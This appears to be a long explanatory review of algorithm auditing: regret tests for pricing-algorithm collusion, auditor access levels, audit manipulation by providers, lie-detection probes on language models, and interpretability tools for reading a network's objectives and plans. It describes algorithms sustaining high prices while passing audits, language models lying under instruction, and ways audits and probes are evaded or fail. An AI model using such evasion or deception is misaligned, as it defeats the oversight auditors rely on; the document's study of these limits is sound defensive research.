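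For example, a shop with a cost of $4 might charge $8 and sell to 90% of visitors, but never try $9. No more people would buy at $9 than at $8, so the auditor assumes the highest possible share, 90%, which gives a profit of $4.50 per visitor instead of $3.60. The shop appears to have given up $0.90 per visitor, even if hardly anyone would have paid $9. The shop can correct the estimate by occasionally charging $9. Hartline and colleagues prove that no method can be more lenient and still reliably fail sellers with high regret.

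They also show how to estimate the price probabilities from the prices if a seller did not record the probabilities. This works if the algorithm changes its probabilities slowly, but nobody has yet designed a test for whether it does.

### How much data is enough

Suppose the regulator wants to pass sellers whose pessimistic regret is at most r and fail those whose regret is at least 2r. With k possible prices, a highest price of p̄, and a probability of at least π for every price the seller uses, both results are correct with probability 1 − α if the number of rounds is at least

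T = 2 · ln(2k²/α) · (k·p̄/r)² · (1/π + 1)²

If a shop could charge only $8 or $10 and used each price at least 5% of the time, the regulator would need about 20 million rounds to tell a regret of $0.30 from one of $0.60 with 95% confidence. With ten possible prices from $1 to $10, each used at least 1% of the time, it would need about 19 billion. If a round is one visitor, a shop with 10 million visitors a day would take more than five years to collect them. Random prices also cost the seller money, but if the shop reduced each price's minimum probability to 0.1%, the regulator would need about 1.8 trillion rounds.

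The formula gives a number that is always enough, even if demand changes in the worst possible way, so a practical test might need far less. Hartline and colleagues acknowledge that the requirement is large and say the method is better suited to online markets with very frequent sales. A regulator could not currently use it with these guarantees on most shops.

### Who gets the wrong result

A seller can fail the test without colluding. A shop owner who charges too much out of ignorance has high regret, and the shop's sales data may look the same as those of a seller that deliberately keeps prices high. Hartline and colleagues reply that profit-seeking sellers can choose from many algorithms that optimise well, so they have no good business reason to use one that doesn't. That is reasonable to expect of a large retailer with its own software team, but a failed test still shows only that the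 seller did not compete effectively. Because the measure counts profit round by round, a shop that sells below cost for a month to attract regular customers might also fail, even though its plan is sensible.

Uncertain costs are a more serious problem, because they let colluding sellers pass. Hartline and colleagues ran two Q-learning programs against each other for a million rounds in the headphone market above, and repeated the experiment 100 times. The prices usually settled at $60 and $65, above the most profitable competitive outcome of $50 and $55. The first shop's estimated regret was about $1.20 at its true cost of $10, but only about $0.30 at an assumed cost of $30. With a limit of $0.60, the shop would fail if the regulator knew its cost, but pass if the regulator considered $30 plausible. It could pass without anyone lying, since the program had the correct cost throughout.

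The comparison leaves out the error margin that the formal test adds to each estimate. If the programs spread their experiments evenly over the 19 possible prices, the published formula gives a margin of about $15,000 for a million rounds. The headphones never cost more than $95, so every seller would fail the test. The estimates in the simulation are clearly more accurate than that, but a regulator would need a tighter formula to use them in enforcement.

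The regulator can narrow the range of costs by examining invoices or comparing similar firms. American competition law already treats some practices, such as price-fixing, as illegal in themselves, while courts judge others by their effects and circumstances. Hartline and colleagues suggest using both approaches, with a fixed rule that sellers must pass the test and a case-by-case investigation of what costs are reasonable. They also suggest that pricing software could log the costs that sellers enter, which would help only if the sellers enter them truthfully.

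### One seller can pass while prices stay high

*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) proves that prices can stay close to the monopoly level when one seller has low regret and the other uses a simple strategy that involves no threats.

Suppose two shops sell identical items that cost them nothing, buyers will pay up to $10, and the cheaper shop gets every sale. Competition should push prices almost to zero. But one shop tosses a coin each round and charges either $5 or $10, whatever its rival does. The other shop uses a learning algorithm with low regret. If the algorithm always charges $4.99, it wins every sale and earns $4.99 a round. If it always charges $9.99, it wins half the rounds but earns slightly more, an average of $4.995 a round. It therefore learns to charge $9.99. Buyers then pay $5 in half the rounds and $9.99 in the other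 half, or about $7.50 on average.

The learning shop passes the audit because it could not have done better against this rival. The coin-tossing shop earns $2.50 a round, far more than it would in a price war. It could take every sale for a while by charging $9.98, but the learning shop would soon learn to undercut it. Neither shop punishes the other for cutting prices, and the coin-tossing shop doesn't react to its rival at all.

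The general result requires only that the second seller earn at least as much as it would by picking prices at random. The guaranteed share of monopoly revenue is small, but numerical tests suggest that prices reach at least 74% of the monopoly level. This holds for every learning algorithm with low external regret, including all those with low calibrated regret.

Hartline and colleagues reply that the audit would catch the other seller. In the example, the coin-tossing shop earns $2.50 when it could have earned $9.98 against the prices its rival actually charged, so its regret is $7.48. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues agree that prices could not stay above the competitive level if both shops had low calibrated regret. The reply is convincing as long as the regulator audits every important seller in the market. A pass for one seller is evidence only about that seller's conduct, so customers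 may still be paying more than the competitive price.

Testing only external regret is too weak to establish that a pricing algorithm competes. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) shows that sellers can sustain arbitrarily high prices even when all of them meet that standard, although two common algorithms reached competitive prices in the paper's simulations.

Auditing every seller separately may miss coordination that appears only when their behavior is compared. *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) considers auctions in which the highest bidder wins and pays its bid. Suppose two bidders each bid a random amount between $0 and $100. If the bids are independent, the higher one averages about $67. If both bidders always bid the same random amount, it averages $50. The auctioneer receives about $17 less on average, but each bidder's own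 bids follow the same distribution in both cases.

Xu and colleagues argue that a regret audit would not separate the two cases either. Honest bidders also deviate somewhat from their best bids, so a regulator has to set the regret limit high enough for them to pass. In their simulations, coordination did not raise regret above that limit, but they have not proved that it never does.

Bidders can coordinate in this way without communicating if they use the same AI model. In a test of 20 language models, the unexplained parts of the bids had a correlation of 0.053 when two bidders used the same model with different instructions, and almost zero when they used different models. This effect is small. Comparing pairs of bidders could reveal a larger one, but honest bidders' bids may also move together. In 24 days of data from auctions on the Ethereum blockchain, a screen that wrongly flagged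 only 5% of honest pairs would have missed any correlation below a threshold of 0.50 to 0.81. Xu and colleagues therefore suggest that regulators count the independent decision-makers in a market. The 40 bidding identities they examined belonged to 23 operators.

### Pricing software in law and enforcement

Lawmakers and enforcers have focused on what information pricing software uses rather than on whether sellers respond competitively to the market. In 2024, the US Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, alleging that it let them share confidential data and align their rents. In a settlement proposed in November 2025, RealPage agreed to stop using competitors' non-public data to set current rents and to train its models on such data only if they were at least 12 months old.

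California and New York passed laws on pricing software in 2025. California's covers software that two or more firms use and that draws on competitors' data. It prohibits firms from using such software as part of a conspiracy, or from coercing others to adopt the prices it recommends. New York's prohibits landlords from using software that coordinates rents. S.232, a bill introduced in the US Senate in January 2025, would ban pricing algorithms that use competitors' non-public data and create a tool for enforcers to audit pricing algorithms. The Senate referred it to the Judiciary Committee.

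Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, criticise these measures because they are meant to suppress information exchange between algorithms. They prove that, in some markets, learning algorithms with low calibrated regret inevitably generate information that helps them earn more than any fixed action would. In their example, a player chooses among three actions. One pays 0.5 in the first half of the game and −1 in the second, another pays −1 and then 1, and the third always pays 0. No fixed action earns more than 0 overall, but a player with low calibrated regret has to switch actions and earns at least 0.25 a round. A regulator that prohibited sellers from benefiting from such patterns would therefore prevent them from learning properly.

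That is a good argument against banning all implicit communication, but a weak one against the laws in California and New York. A shop that adjusts its prices to its own sales is very different from a landlord who receives a rival's confidential rents through a shared supplier. Hartline and colleagues themselves recommend closer scrutiny of shared suppliers and of data from competitors. They also propose a safe harbour that would legally protect sellers whose algorithms pass a statistical test, but none of the laws described here contains one.

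Enforcers may also expect companies to understand their own software. Fish and colleagues quote a 2026 speech in which Daniel Glad, a senior criminal antitrust official at the Justice Department, told companies that "'The model did it' is not compliance." He said that a company cannot claim to take compliance seriously if nobody there understands how its pricing technology works. A seller that passed a regret test would have evidence that its algorithm competed during the test period, but might still not understand how the algorithm works.

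### Where else the test could work

To run a regret audit, an auditor must be able to measure the payoff and estimate what the alternatives would have produced. Both are possible in pricing, since profit is in dollars and a seller can try another price within minutes. Online advertising auctions are even easier to audit because the platform knows every bid and its own rules, so it can calculate exactly what an advertiser would have won and paid with a different bid. Hartline describes how economists have used auction records to infer what a click is worth to an advertiser, just as an auditor infers a seller's cost in the pricing audit.

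Loans take years to show a payoff. To estimate what the alternatives would have earned, a bank would have to approve at random some applicants it would otherwise refuse, and lose money on those who default. A hospital could not assign emergency patients to treatment at random just to make its software auditable. A company that builds a network of warehouses chooses once and never sees the profit it would have made from the network it rejected.

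The auditor also has to specify the payoff before calculating anything. The pricing test checks whether the algorithm's choices are consistent with pursuing profit at some plausible cost, but it doesn't identify the algorithm's objective. For a language model that gives advice, an auditor may have no agreed payoff to measure, and the model may have an objective that isn't evident from its answers.

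## How much access, data and computing power an auditor needs

An auditor of a language model that gives advice has no agreed payoff to measure, so they may ask to look inside the model or read the company's records of how it was trained. Companies often resist such requests. The dispute has mostly been about how much of a model an auditor should see, but an auditor can also learn more by sending more queries or using more computing power to analyse the answers.

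### Three kinds of access

With black-box access, an auditor can send invented applications to a lender's credit model and see the scores. White-box access also lets the auditor examine the model's internals, including its weights (the numbers set during training) and its activations (the numbers it computes while processing an application). Companies can also grant access to only some of this information, such as the probabilities a language model assigns to possible next words.

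*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) adds outside-the-box access, which covers source code, training data, documents and the results of the company's own tests. An auditor might learn from the lender's documents that it trained the model only on people who had already obtained a loan, which the scores alone would not reveal.

### Whether queries are enough

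In early 2024, outside audits of the leading AI systems relied mainly on black-box access. Casper and colleagues give several reasons why this is not enough. Queries can show that a failure exists, but without further assumptions, no finite number of them can rule out others. For example, testing a random sample of ordinary cases can put an upper bound on the overall fault rate, but it is unlikely to reveal a failure that only a very unusual input triggers.

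An auditor who can only send queries can't test the parts of a system separately. If a chatbot refuses a dangerous request, a filter may have blocked an answer that the model itself would still give if someone removed the filter.

White-box access makes the search for failures more efficient. The auditor can calculate a gradient, which shows how small changes in the input would affect the output, and follow it towards inputs that cause failures. People typing test questions would be very unlikely to find some of these inputs. An auditor who can fine-tune the model (train it a little further) can also check whether harmful abilities the company tried to remove come back.

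Access to a model's internals may also provide evidence that a problem is absent. Suppose an auditor worries that a chatbot adapts its answers to please conservative or liberal users. An auditor who can only query the chatbot can only collect example answers. An auditor with access to its activations can train a classifier on them to predict whether the user is conservative or liberal. Casper and colleagues argue that if the classifier fails, this is stronger evidence than example answers that the chatbot does not adapt. But a classifier can also fail because it is too weak or has too few training examples, so the auditor would have to rule out those causes first.

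Training data can expose problems at their source. Researchers who examined widely used datasets found hateful and child-abuse-related content that others had overlooked.

Cen and Alur (2024) argue in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that every auditor should have at least black-box access, because other evidence does not show what the finished system does. Two models trained on the same data can behave differently, since a model also depends on its training method, network design and starting weights. Around 2017, for example, Facebook's News Feed algorithm gave an emoji reaction five times the weight of a like, which spread emotional posts more widely. An auditor who saw this weighting might have questioned it, but would have had to test the finished system to learn how much it promoted such posts.

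Cen and Alur compare black-box access to crash-testing a car. The tester doesn't need the blueprints, can try conditions that have not yet occurred on the road, and can repeat the same test on every model. They also say that the results are bound to match how the AI system behaves in practice, whereas people in a hiring department could pretend to be fairer while an auditor was watching. The results are bound to match only if the company gives the auditor access to the same system its customers use.

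The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Cen and Alur accept that auditors can't learn about developers' intentions or practices from queries, and Casper and colleagues accept that queries are useful. They differ over how much further access should be routine. The right amount depends on the question the audit has to answer. New York City's Local Law 144, for example, requires yearly bias audits of hiring software, which compare how often the software selects people of each sex and ethnic group. Queries are enough to estimate those rates, but they are a poor way to find out whether a model would regain a dangerous ability after a little more training.

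### Measuring what each resource is worth

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured how much an audit improves with more access, which neither of the papers above did. They studied three audit tasks, using a probe in place of an auditor. The probe is a small neural network trained to do the audit from whatever an auditor would be allowed to see.

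The researchers varied how much of the audited model the probe could see, how many queries it could use, and how many parameters, or adjustable numbers, it had. The number of parameters represents the auditor's computing power. They trained probes for every combination and tested them on examples they had held back.

They could then look for different combinations that worked equally well. If 1,000 queries without access to the system's internals gave the same accuracy as 100 queries with it, a company that wanted to keep its internals private could offer the auditor more queries instead.

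### Estimating a fairness gap

One task was to estimate a classifier's fairness gap, the difference between its average predictions for two groups. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers on artificial data, adjusting the training so that the gaps varied widely. They trained the probe on 1,155 classifiers and their true gaps, then tested it on 253 others.

Raising the number of queries from 4 to 100 reduced the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points, as long as the probe had at least 10,000 parameters. Using a larger probe reduced it by 2 to 10 points, depending on the number of queries. Access to the classifiers' internals reduced it by only 1 to 3 points.

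Access to a classifier's internals adds little when an auditor is measuring the gap in approval rates between two groups, because black-box access already shows the outputs used to calculate it. The main problem is sampling error. If the classifier approves about half of each group, an auditor who simply compares 50 answers from each will be off by about 8 percentage points on average. With 5,000 answers from each group, the average error falls to about 0.8 points.

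### Detecting manipulated answers

In another task, the developer sometimes reported the model's response to a different input from the one the auditor sent. The probe had to distinguish these manipulated responses from honest ones. This task also used small classifiers and artificial data.

The researchers measured success by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that the probe gives a random manipulated response a higher suspicion score than a random honest one. A perfect probe has an AUROC of 1, while guessing gives 0.5.

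When the probe was given only yes-or-no predictions, its AUROC stayed at about 0.50, no better than chance, however many queries or parameters it had. A loan model's "yes", for example, looks the same whichever application produced it. Adding the raw score behind each prediction raised the AUROC by 0.08 on average, and adding the network's hidden layer nearest the output raised it by 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the layer nearest the input added another 0.05, probably because it holds information about the input that later layers discard. Using more than about 100 queries per model helped little, and larger probes rarely helped.

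These increases bring the average to only about 0.69, although this includes probes with very little data. The auditor must also be able to trust the internals. Goyal and colleagues point out that a developer would find it harder to fake many layers of activations than to change one answer, but an auditor would need a sophisticated probe and many samples to detect the fakes.

### Detecting lies

For lie detection, the researchers used four openly available language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The conversations came from Liars' Bench, a public collection in which every reply is labelled as honest or a lie. Each model was told either to be truthful or to deceive, and then said whether a statement was true. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise got right. The probe received the question and the reply, but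 not the instruction.

| What the auditor has | AUROC | Lies caught if 1% of honest replies raise a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 100 transcripts, no internals | 0.73 | 7% |
| 3,000 transcripts, no internals | 0.90 | 30% |
| 100 transcripts, one internal layer | 0.92 | 37% |
| 3,000 transcripts, one internal layer | 0.98 | 72% |
| 3,000 transcripts, all layers tested, new kinds of lie | 0.67 | 4% |

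The last column is a rough conversion that assumes the scores of lies and of honest replies follow bell curves of the same width. It shows why small differences near the top of the AUROC scale matter. An auditor who checks millions of replies can tolerate few false alarms, and at such a low false-alarm rate, a detector with an AUROC of 0.98 catches about twice as many lies as one with 0.92.

Almost all the benefit of access came from the layer nearest the output, which added 0.13 on average. Each further layer added 0.01 or less. With 3,000 transcripts, a probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

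The averages hide large differences between models. With only the text of the reply, AUROC ranged from 0.78 for Mistral to 0.91 for Gemma, and full access added 0.21 for Mistral and 0.08 for Gemma. For Mistral, access to deeper layers kept improving results, and more data could make up for a lack of access to internals. A regulator that set access rules after testing one model could therefore demand too much or too little access for another.

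The probes did much worse on kinds of lies they were not trained on. For example, a model might deny knowing an answer because the user has stated a harmful purpose or, as part of a game, contradict its established description of itself. With the most data and access, AUROC fell from 0.99 on the familiar kind of lie to an average of 0.67 on the new kinds. When models lied by choosing a different answer under pressure, AUROC was 0.49 for Llama and 0.47 for Mistral, no better than guessing.

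Training on more transcripts of the original kind made these results slightly worse on average. The probe may have learned to recognise traces of the instruction to deceive rather than to recognise lying in general. Consistent with this, performance on Llama fell least in the game, where the model may also have been instructed to lie. An auditor rarely knows in advance what kind of lie a model will tell, so 0.67 is a more realistic guide than 0.99 to how such a probe would perform in an audit.

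### How far the results apply

The classifiers in the fairness and manipulation tasks have only five inputs and 56 hidden units each, and all their data are artificial. A commercial credit model may use hundreds of variables, and nobody knows whether its internals would be more informative or just harder to interpret. The language models are realistic in size, but the conversations come from a benchmark instead of ordinary use. Goyal and colleagues also did not test access to weights or training data. Such access helped one team find a model's hidden objective in an auditing game.

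The charts show, for each combination, the run out of 64 that did best on the test examples. An auditor who didn't know the right answers couldn't tell which run was best, so the charts somewhat overstate what such an auditor could achieve. But a better method might achieve more with the same resources.

The researchers also needed full access and the right answers to train the probes. An auditor of a real credit model would not have 1,155 similar models with known gaps to learn from, so the study is better evidence of which resources help with which tasks than of how accurate a real audit would be.

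### When a company recognises the audit

Regulators often have to announce an audit, and their queries may arrive through a special channel. A company that recognises the queries can give the auditor different answers from those its customers get. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Reuters report that Meta removed scam adverts that Japanese regulators were likely to find, while avoiding the cost of checking advertisers systematically. Discrepancies can also be unintentional. During a 2020 study of political polarisation on Facebook, the algorithm changed without notice.

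A few false answers can change the result of a fairness audit. Suppose an auditor sends 400 applications, 200 from each of two groups. One answer changes a group's approval rate by half a percentage point, so two false answers can hide a full point of unfairness. In general, if the true gap is d, the auditor allows a gap of ε, and the smaller group has n applications, the company must falsify at least

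(|d| − ε) × n

answers to pass. If the smaller group had only 40 of the 400 applications, a single false answer could hide 2.5 points.

A company could also answer an auditor's queries honestly and change its model after the audit. If the new model produced the same outputs for those queries, repeating them would not reveal the change. This problem is greater for models with more capacity, meaning those that can fit a wider range of patterns. If a credit score is a straight-line function of income, the scores at two different incomes determine everyone's score. A very flexible model could keep the same scores for a thousand audited applicants and give quite different scores to all others.

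Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, worked out how much an audit can rule out. The difference between two groups' approval rates can lie anywhere from −1 to 1, a range of 2. Suppose the auditor has asked about a share s₁ of all possible applicants in one group and s₀ in the other. If the model can fit any pattern of answers, the range of gaps that a changed model could have is still

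2 − (s₁ + s₀)

After an audit of 10% of each group, the range is 1.8. The auditor cannot narrow it further by choosing questions carefully, because any set that covers the same share of each group does exactly as well as a random one.

The researchers tested the idea on three standard datasets, auditing 10% of the cases. On the two larger datasets, simple linear models left little room for change. On the income data, the most flexible tree-based models left almost the whole range open. The effect was weaker on the COMPAS data, which none of the models could fit closely.

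A random sample remains valid evidence about the model the auditor tested, but the auditor needs separate evidence that the company still uses that model. The zero-knowledge proofs described earlier could provide it.

Even complete access has a limit, because under standard cryptographic assumptions some planted behaviour cannot be found by any efficient inspection.

### Checking answers against other evidence

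An auditor who already knows some of the right answers can check the company's answers against them. For example, a regulator of social media could collect posts that clearly follow a platform's rules and see whether the platform says it would remove them. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) propose in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* that the auditor measure the platform's error on such a dataset. A platform that changes answers to look fair will usually make more mistakes, so an error above a set limit suggests manipulation.

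The auditor must keep the dataset secret. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that if a platform knows everything the auditor expects, it can always give answers that look fair and honest, as long as such answers exist. A public benchmark is therefore a poor basis for this check.

Choosing the error limit is also difficult. A strict limit may make an honest company with an inaccurate model look dishonest, while a loose one gives a dishonest company more room to deceive the auditor. The paper's guarantees assume that an honest company always stays within the limit. In lending, the auditor also doesn't know whether rejected applicants would have repaid their loans.

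Another defence is for an auditor to ask the same question through the official audit channel and through an ordinary customer account, then compare the answers. Cen and Alur describe "sock puppet audits", in which auditors write programs that act as ordinary users of an online platform. A language model's answers may vary by chance, so an auditor would have to repeat each question many times before concluding that the two channels differ.

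### Hiding which queries count

In August 2026, Godinot and colleagues proposed a protocol that conceals which queries belong to the audit:

1. The auditor and the company agree on a large set of cases.
2. The company records its model's answer to every case and sends the auditor a fingerprint of the list, so that it cannot change the answers later.
3. The auditor looks up the answers to a random selection of cases. A cryptographic method called private information retrieval prevents the company from learning which ones.
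4. The auditor calculates the fairness gap, and also checks a few cases whose true answers are known from elsewhere, such as the company's public service.

A company that doesn't know which answers count has to falsify more of them to be confident of passing, so the known cases are more likely to expose it. If it falsifies m of N answers and the auditor includes k known cases, the chance of catching it is

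1 − (1 − q·m/N)^k

where q is the chance that the company fails to recognise a known case as a trap.

In a test on the COMPAS data, a company tried to hide half of the gap between racial groups. In an ordinary audit of 1,389 cases, it had to falsify 39 answers, and an auditor with 50 known cases would catch it 68% of the time. Under the protocol, with an agreed set of 2,778 cases, it falsified 156 answers, and the detection rate rose to 90%. In the other tests, the rate typically almost doubled unless it was already high. But it stayed very low, rising from 1.5% to 2.8%, for a dataset of social media posts in which the smaller group made up 8% of the cases.

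These results probably overstate the improvement. The researchers use a very cautious formula for sampling error, so their figure of 156 false answers would remove the entire gap, although the company only needs to halve it. A standard estimate suggests that about 95 false answers would give the company the 80% chance of passing that the test assumes. The auditor would then catch the company about 75% of the time, not much more often than in an ordinary audit.

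The protocol takes little computing power. One private lookup took around a millisecond in a database big enough for about a million yes-or-no answers. But the company still knows the agreed set, so it could answer all those cases differently from real customers' requests. A pass also means little if the set doesn't resemble those requests. The auditor could avoid an agreed set by sending encrypted queries that the model processes without decrypting them, but this would take far more computing power and often require changes to the model.

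### Confidentiality and how to protect it

Companies object that auditors could leak trade secrets, expose personal data or make a model easier to steal and misuse. These concerns are legitimate, but they also apply to black-box access. Goyal and colleagues cite research in which people used ordinary queries to extract training data or work out characteristics of a model.

Several laws protect confidentiality. California's privacy law does not require businesses to reveal trade secrets under its rules on risk assessments. The GDPR requires measures to be necessary and proportionate, and the EU's Digital Services Act requires auditors of large platforms to keep what they learn confidential.

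Companies can also use confidentiality to avoid scrutiny. In 2021, while lobbying on the EU's AI Act, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to check an AI system, such as testing its inputs and outputs, than accessing its source code. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated and propose technical, physical and legal safeguards that would allow deeper access.

An auditor could develop an analysis program on a mock model with mock data, then send it to the company, which would run it on its own servers and return the results. The weights would stay on those servers. Deciding what the company can safely return is difficult, because some results would let an auditor reconstruct the weights, while a small subset of the weights might be harmless to share. Casper and colleagues therefore suggest a procedure for settling disputes about particular requests. They acknowledge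 that designing a system that is both flexible and secure is an open research problem.

For more flexible access, auditors could work in a secure room at the company. The International Atomic Energy Agency already inspects nuclear facilities on site, with more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries. Contracts could bind AI auditors to secrecy, and laws could bar conflicts of interest, as they do in financial auditing. Casper and colleagues argue that a company's own staff may be more likely to leak secrets than auditors, since competitors regularly try to recruit them. But they are unsure whether, without new laws, companies could enforce the rules on auditors as firmly as on employees.

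The law could also give companies a reason to share evidence. Cen and Alur treat an audit as a statistical test that starts from a presumption. If the auditor must presume that a hiring program is fair until shown otherwise, the employer benefits from disclosing as little as possible. If the auditor presumes that the program is unfair, the employer has to supply enough evidence to show that it is fair. Local Law 144 requires "statistically significant" results but does not specify which presumption applies.

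Regulators may also be able to ask for less access. A few evaluators embedded in an AI company could have extensive access, while a larger number of more independent auditors could work with less. For a fairness audit, a lender could keep its model's weights private and allow thousands of extra queries instead. For lie detection, an AI company could provide the activations of one layer instead of the whole model, though the results for Mistral are a reason to test this on the audited model first.

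## What interpretability research adds to an audit

If an AI company gives an auditor one layer of a model's activations, the auditor receives thousands of unlabelled numbers for every word the model processes. Interpretability researchers try to work out what these numbers represent and how the model uses them. Unlike an explainer, which describes a model's outputs from outside, interpretability tools examine the computation that produces them.

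Suppose a bank uses a neural network to place trades for its clients. An auditor would want to know:

- its objective, which might be the clients' returns or the bank's commissions
- its picture of the situation, such as whether it has detected that a market is about to close, or that the trades are only a test
- its search procedure, if it has one, since it might compare several sequences of trades or just respond to familiar patterns
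- the constraints it respects, such as whether it treats a $1 million limit on each trade as fixed or exceeds it when the expected profit is high enough

An auditor who could reliably read all of this would understand how the network makes decisions in general, and would have much less reason to review how it reached each one.

### Probes and sparse autoencoders

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some fact from a network's activations. A linear probe has a set of weights w_k for each possible answer k. It multiplies the activations g by each set and picks the answer with the highest score, w_k·g. For example, researchers could collect the trading network's activations on calm and volatile days and train a probe to tell the two kinds of day apart. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* used probes to find many human chess concepts in AlphaZero, a program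 that learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games.

A probe can succeed even if the network never uses the information. To test for this, researchers intervene. They add the probe's weights for one answer to the activations,

g′ = g + w_k

and check whether the network then behaves as if that answer were true. If adding the weights for "volatile" doesn't change the trades, the probe has found information that the network may be ignoring. Probes also find only what someone trained them to find, and the lie detectors described earlier, which were probes, mostly failed on new kinds of lie.

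A sparse autoencoder doesn't require researchers to choose a question first. It is a second network that learns to rebuild the activations from a long list of features, using only a few at a time:

g ≈ Σ f_i·d_i

Here d_i is the pattern of activations for feature i, and f_i is the feature's strength, which is usually zero. Researchers label a feature, for example as "government regulation", by looking at the texts in which it is strongest. They test the label by turning the feature up or down and checking that the output changes to match. The rebuilt activations never exactly match the originals, so the features always leave out part of what the network computed.

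### Tracing circuits and putting activations into words

Circuit tracing shows how features affect one another by producing a graph that runs from the words of a prompt, through intermediate features, to the model's answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph led from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". They also found that when the model writes a rhyming couplet, it often selects the rhyming word before it starts the line.

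Each graph describes one answer to one prompt, and the researchers got satisfying insight from the graphs for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. An auditor who relied on these graphs would still have to review decisions one at a time.

Newer tools describe activations in ordinary language. Activation oracles, which Adam Karvonen and colleagues introduced in 2025, are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, such as "Is this model planning to refuse?" They are easy to use, but their answers are often wrong. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) tested four oracles on questions they could answer only from the activations, and the oracles were right on 17% to 65% of the samples. They also lack a reliable measure of confidence, so an auditor can't easily tell which answers to trust.

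Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, list hallucinations and vagueness among the problems with activation oracles. They changed the training in four ways, which made the oracles more pleasant to use but only slightly more capable. They also warn that an oracle may do well in tests by reconstructing the text the model was reading, which an auditor usually already has. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that further training can leave oracles with blind spots for specific concepts, so an oracle's failure to mention a concept is weak evidence that the concept is absent.

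*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for training two language models together. One describes an activation in words, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* explains that the pair's score depends on how closely the rebuilt activation matches the original, so nobody has to supply correct descriptions for training. Anthropic uses the method in the safety tests it runs before releasing a model.

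A high score means that the description contains enough information to rebuild the activation, but individual statements in it can still be false. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) reports that the descriptions make verifiably false claims about the text the model was reading, and that more training does not make this less frequent. Claims about the text are easy to check, but *How robust are natural language autoencoders* points out that researchers have no correct answers against which to check claims about the model's computation. An auditor should therefore treat a description as a lead and test it by intervening on the model or designing prompts that would confirm it.

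### Finding search inside game-playing networks

Researchers have made the most progress on search, mainly by studying networks that play games. Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with a conventional search program. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues removed the search program and studied whether the network looks ahead on its own in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024). They used about 22,500 puzzles that the network solves but a smaller version does not.

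They relied on a method called activation patching:

1. Run the network on a puzzle and record the probability it gives to the winning move.
2. Make a small change to the board, such as removing a pawn, so that a different move is best, and run the network again.
3. Repeat the original run, but replace the activations for one square in one layer with those from the changed board.
4. Measure how far the probability of the winning move falls.

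In a typical chess puzzle, the player moves, the opponent replies, and the player moves again. If the network looks ahead, the square where the player's second move will land should affect its choice of first move. Replacing that square's activations in a late layer was equivalent, on average, to cutting the winning move's probability from 50% to 13%. For the most important of the 61 squares with no special role, it was equivalent to a drop from 50% to about 37%.

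The researchers also found a single connection that carries information from the square of the later move to the square of the immediate move. Removing this one connection, out of about 1.5 million, cut the winning move's odds by more than three-quarters in over 10% of the puzzles. A probe could read the player's second move from the activations with 92% accuracy. A follow-up paper, *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025), found that the network can process positions up to seven moves ahead and considers several lines of play, although this varies greatly between positions.

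*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network trained to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets and a wrong push can make the puzzle impossible to finish. The network learned by trial and error, without being given a model of the game. The researchers then trained probes to predict whether the network would later push a box off each square, and in which direction. The predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets, and they became more accurate when the researchers made the network wait five turns before moving.

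Bush and colleagues tested whether these plans controlled the network's behaviour by designing levels with a short route and a long one. The network normally took the short route. Adding probe weights to a few squares made it walk the long way in 90% to 99% of attempts, depending on the layer changed, and push a box the long way in 56% to 81%. Random changes of similar size succeeded in at most 34% of attempts.

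*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker et al., 2025) explains much of the procedure that a similar network uses to plan. The network extends routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. At a wall, negative values stop a route and erase its last few steps, so another route can replace it. The researchers understood this procedure well enough to adjust it. When they strengthened the weights that extend routes, a network trained on 10 × 10 boards solved a 40 × 40 level.

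The network's memory has 96 channels, each a grid of numbers covering the board. Taufeeque and colleagues identified 59 that hold plans. When they erased what these channels had stored from earlier turns, the share of levels solved fell by 58%. Doing the same to the other 37 reduced it by 11%. Although the network is small and this is one of the most complete accounts of a learned search, they could not interpret 21 of those 37 channels, more than a fifth of all 96.

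The same work offers a rare example of how a network represents a constraint, in the negative values at walls. But the game makes it impossible to push a box through a wall. These experiments don't test how a network represents a rule it could break, such as a trading limit.

### When a network finds the right move and plays another

An auditor who has found a network's search procedure may still be unable to predict its decisions. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) show this for the chess network Leela in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*. They applied Leela's final step, which turns activations into a choice of move, to each earlier layer to see which move the network would have played if the computation had stopped there. In thousands of puzzles, the winning move was the top choice at a middle layer but not in the final output. Almost half of these puzzles had a solution that ended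 in checkmate.

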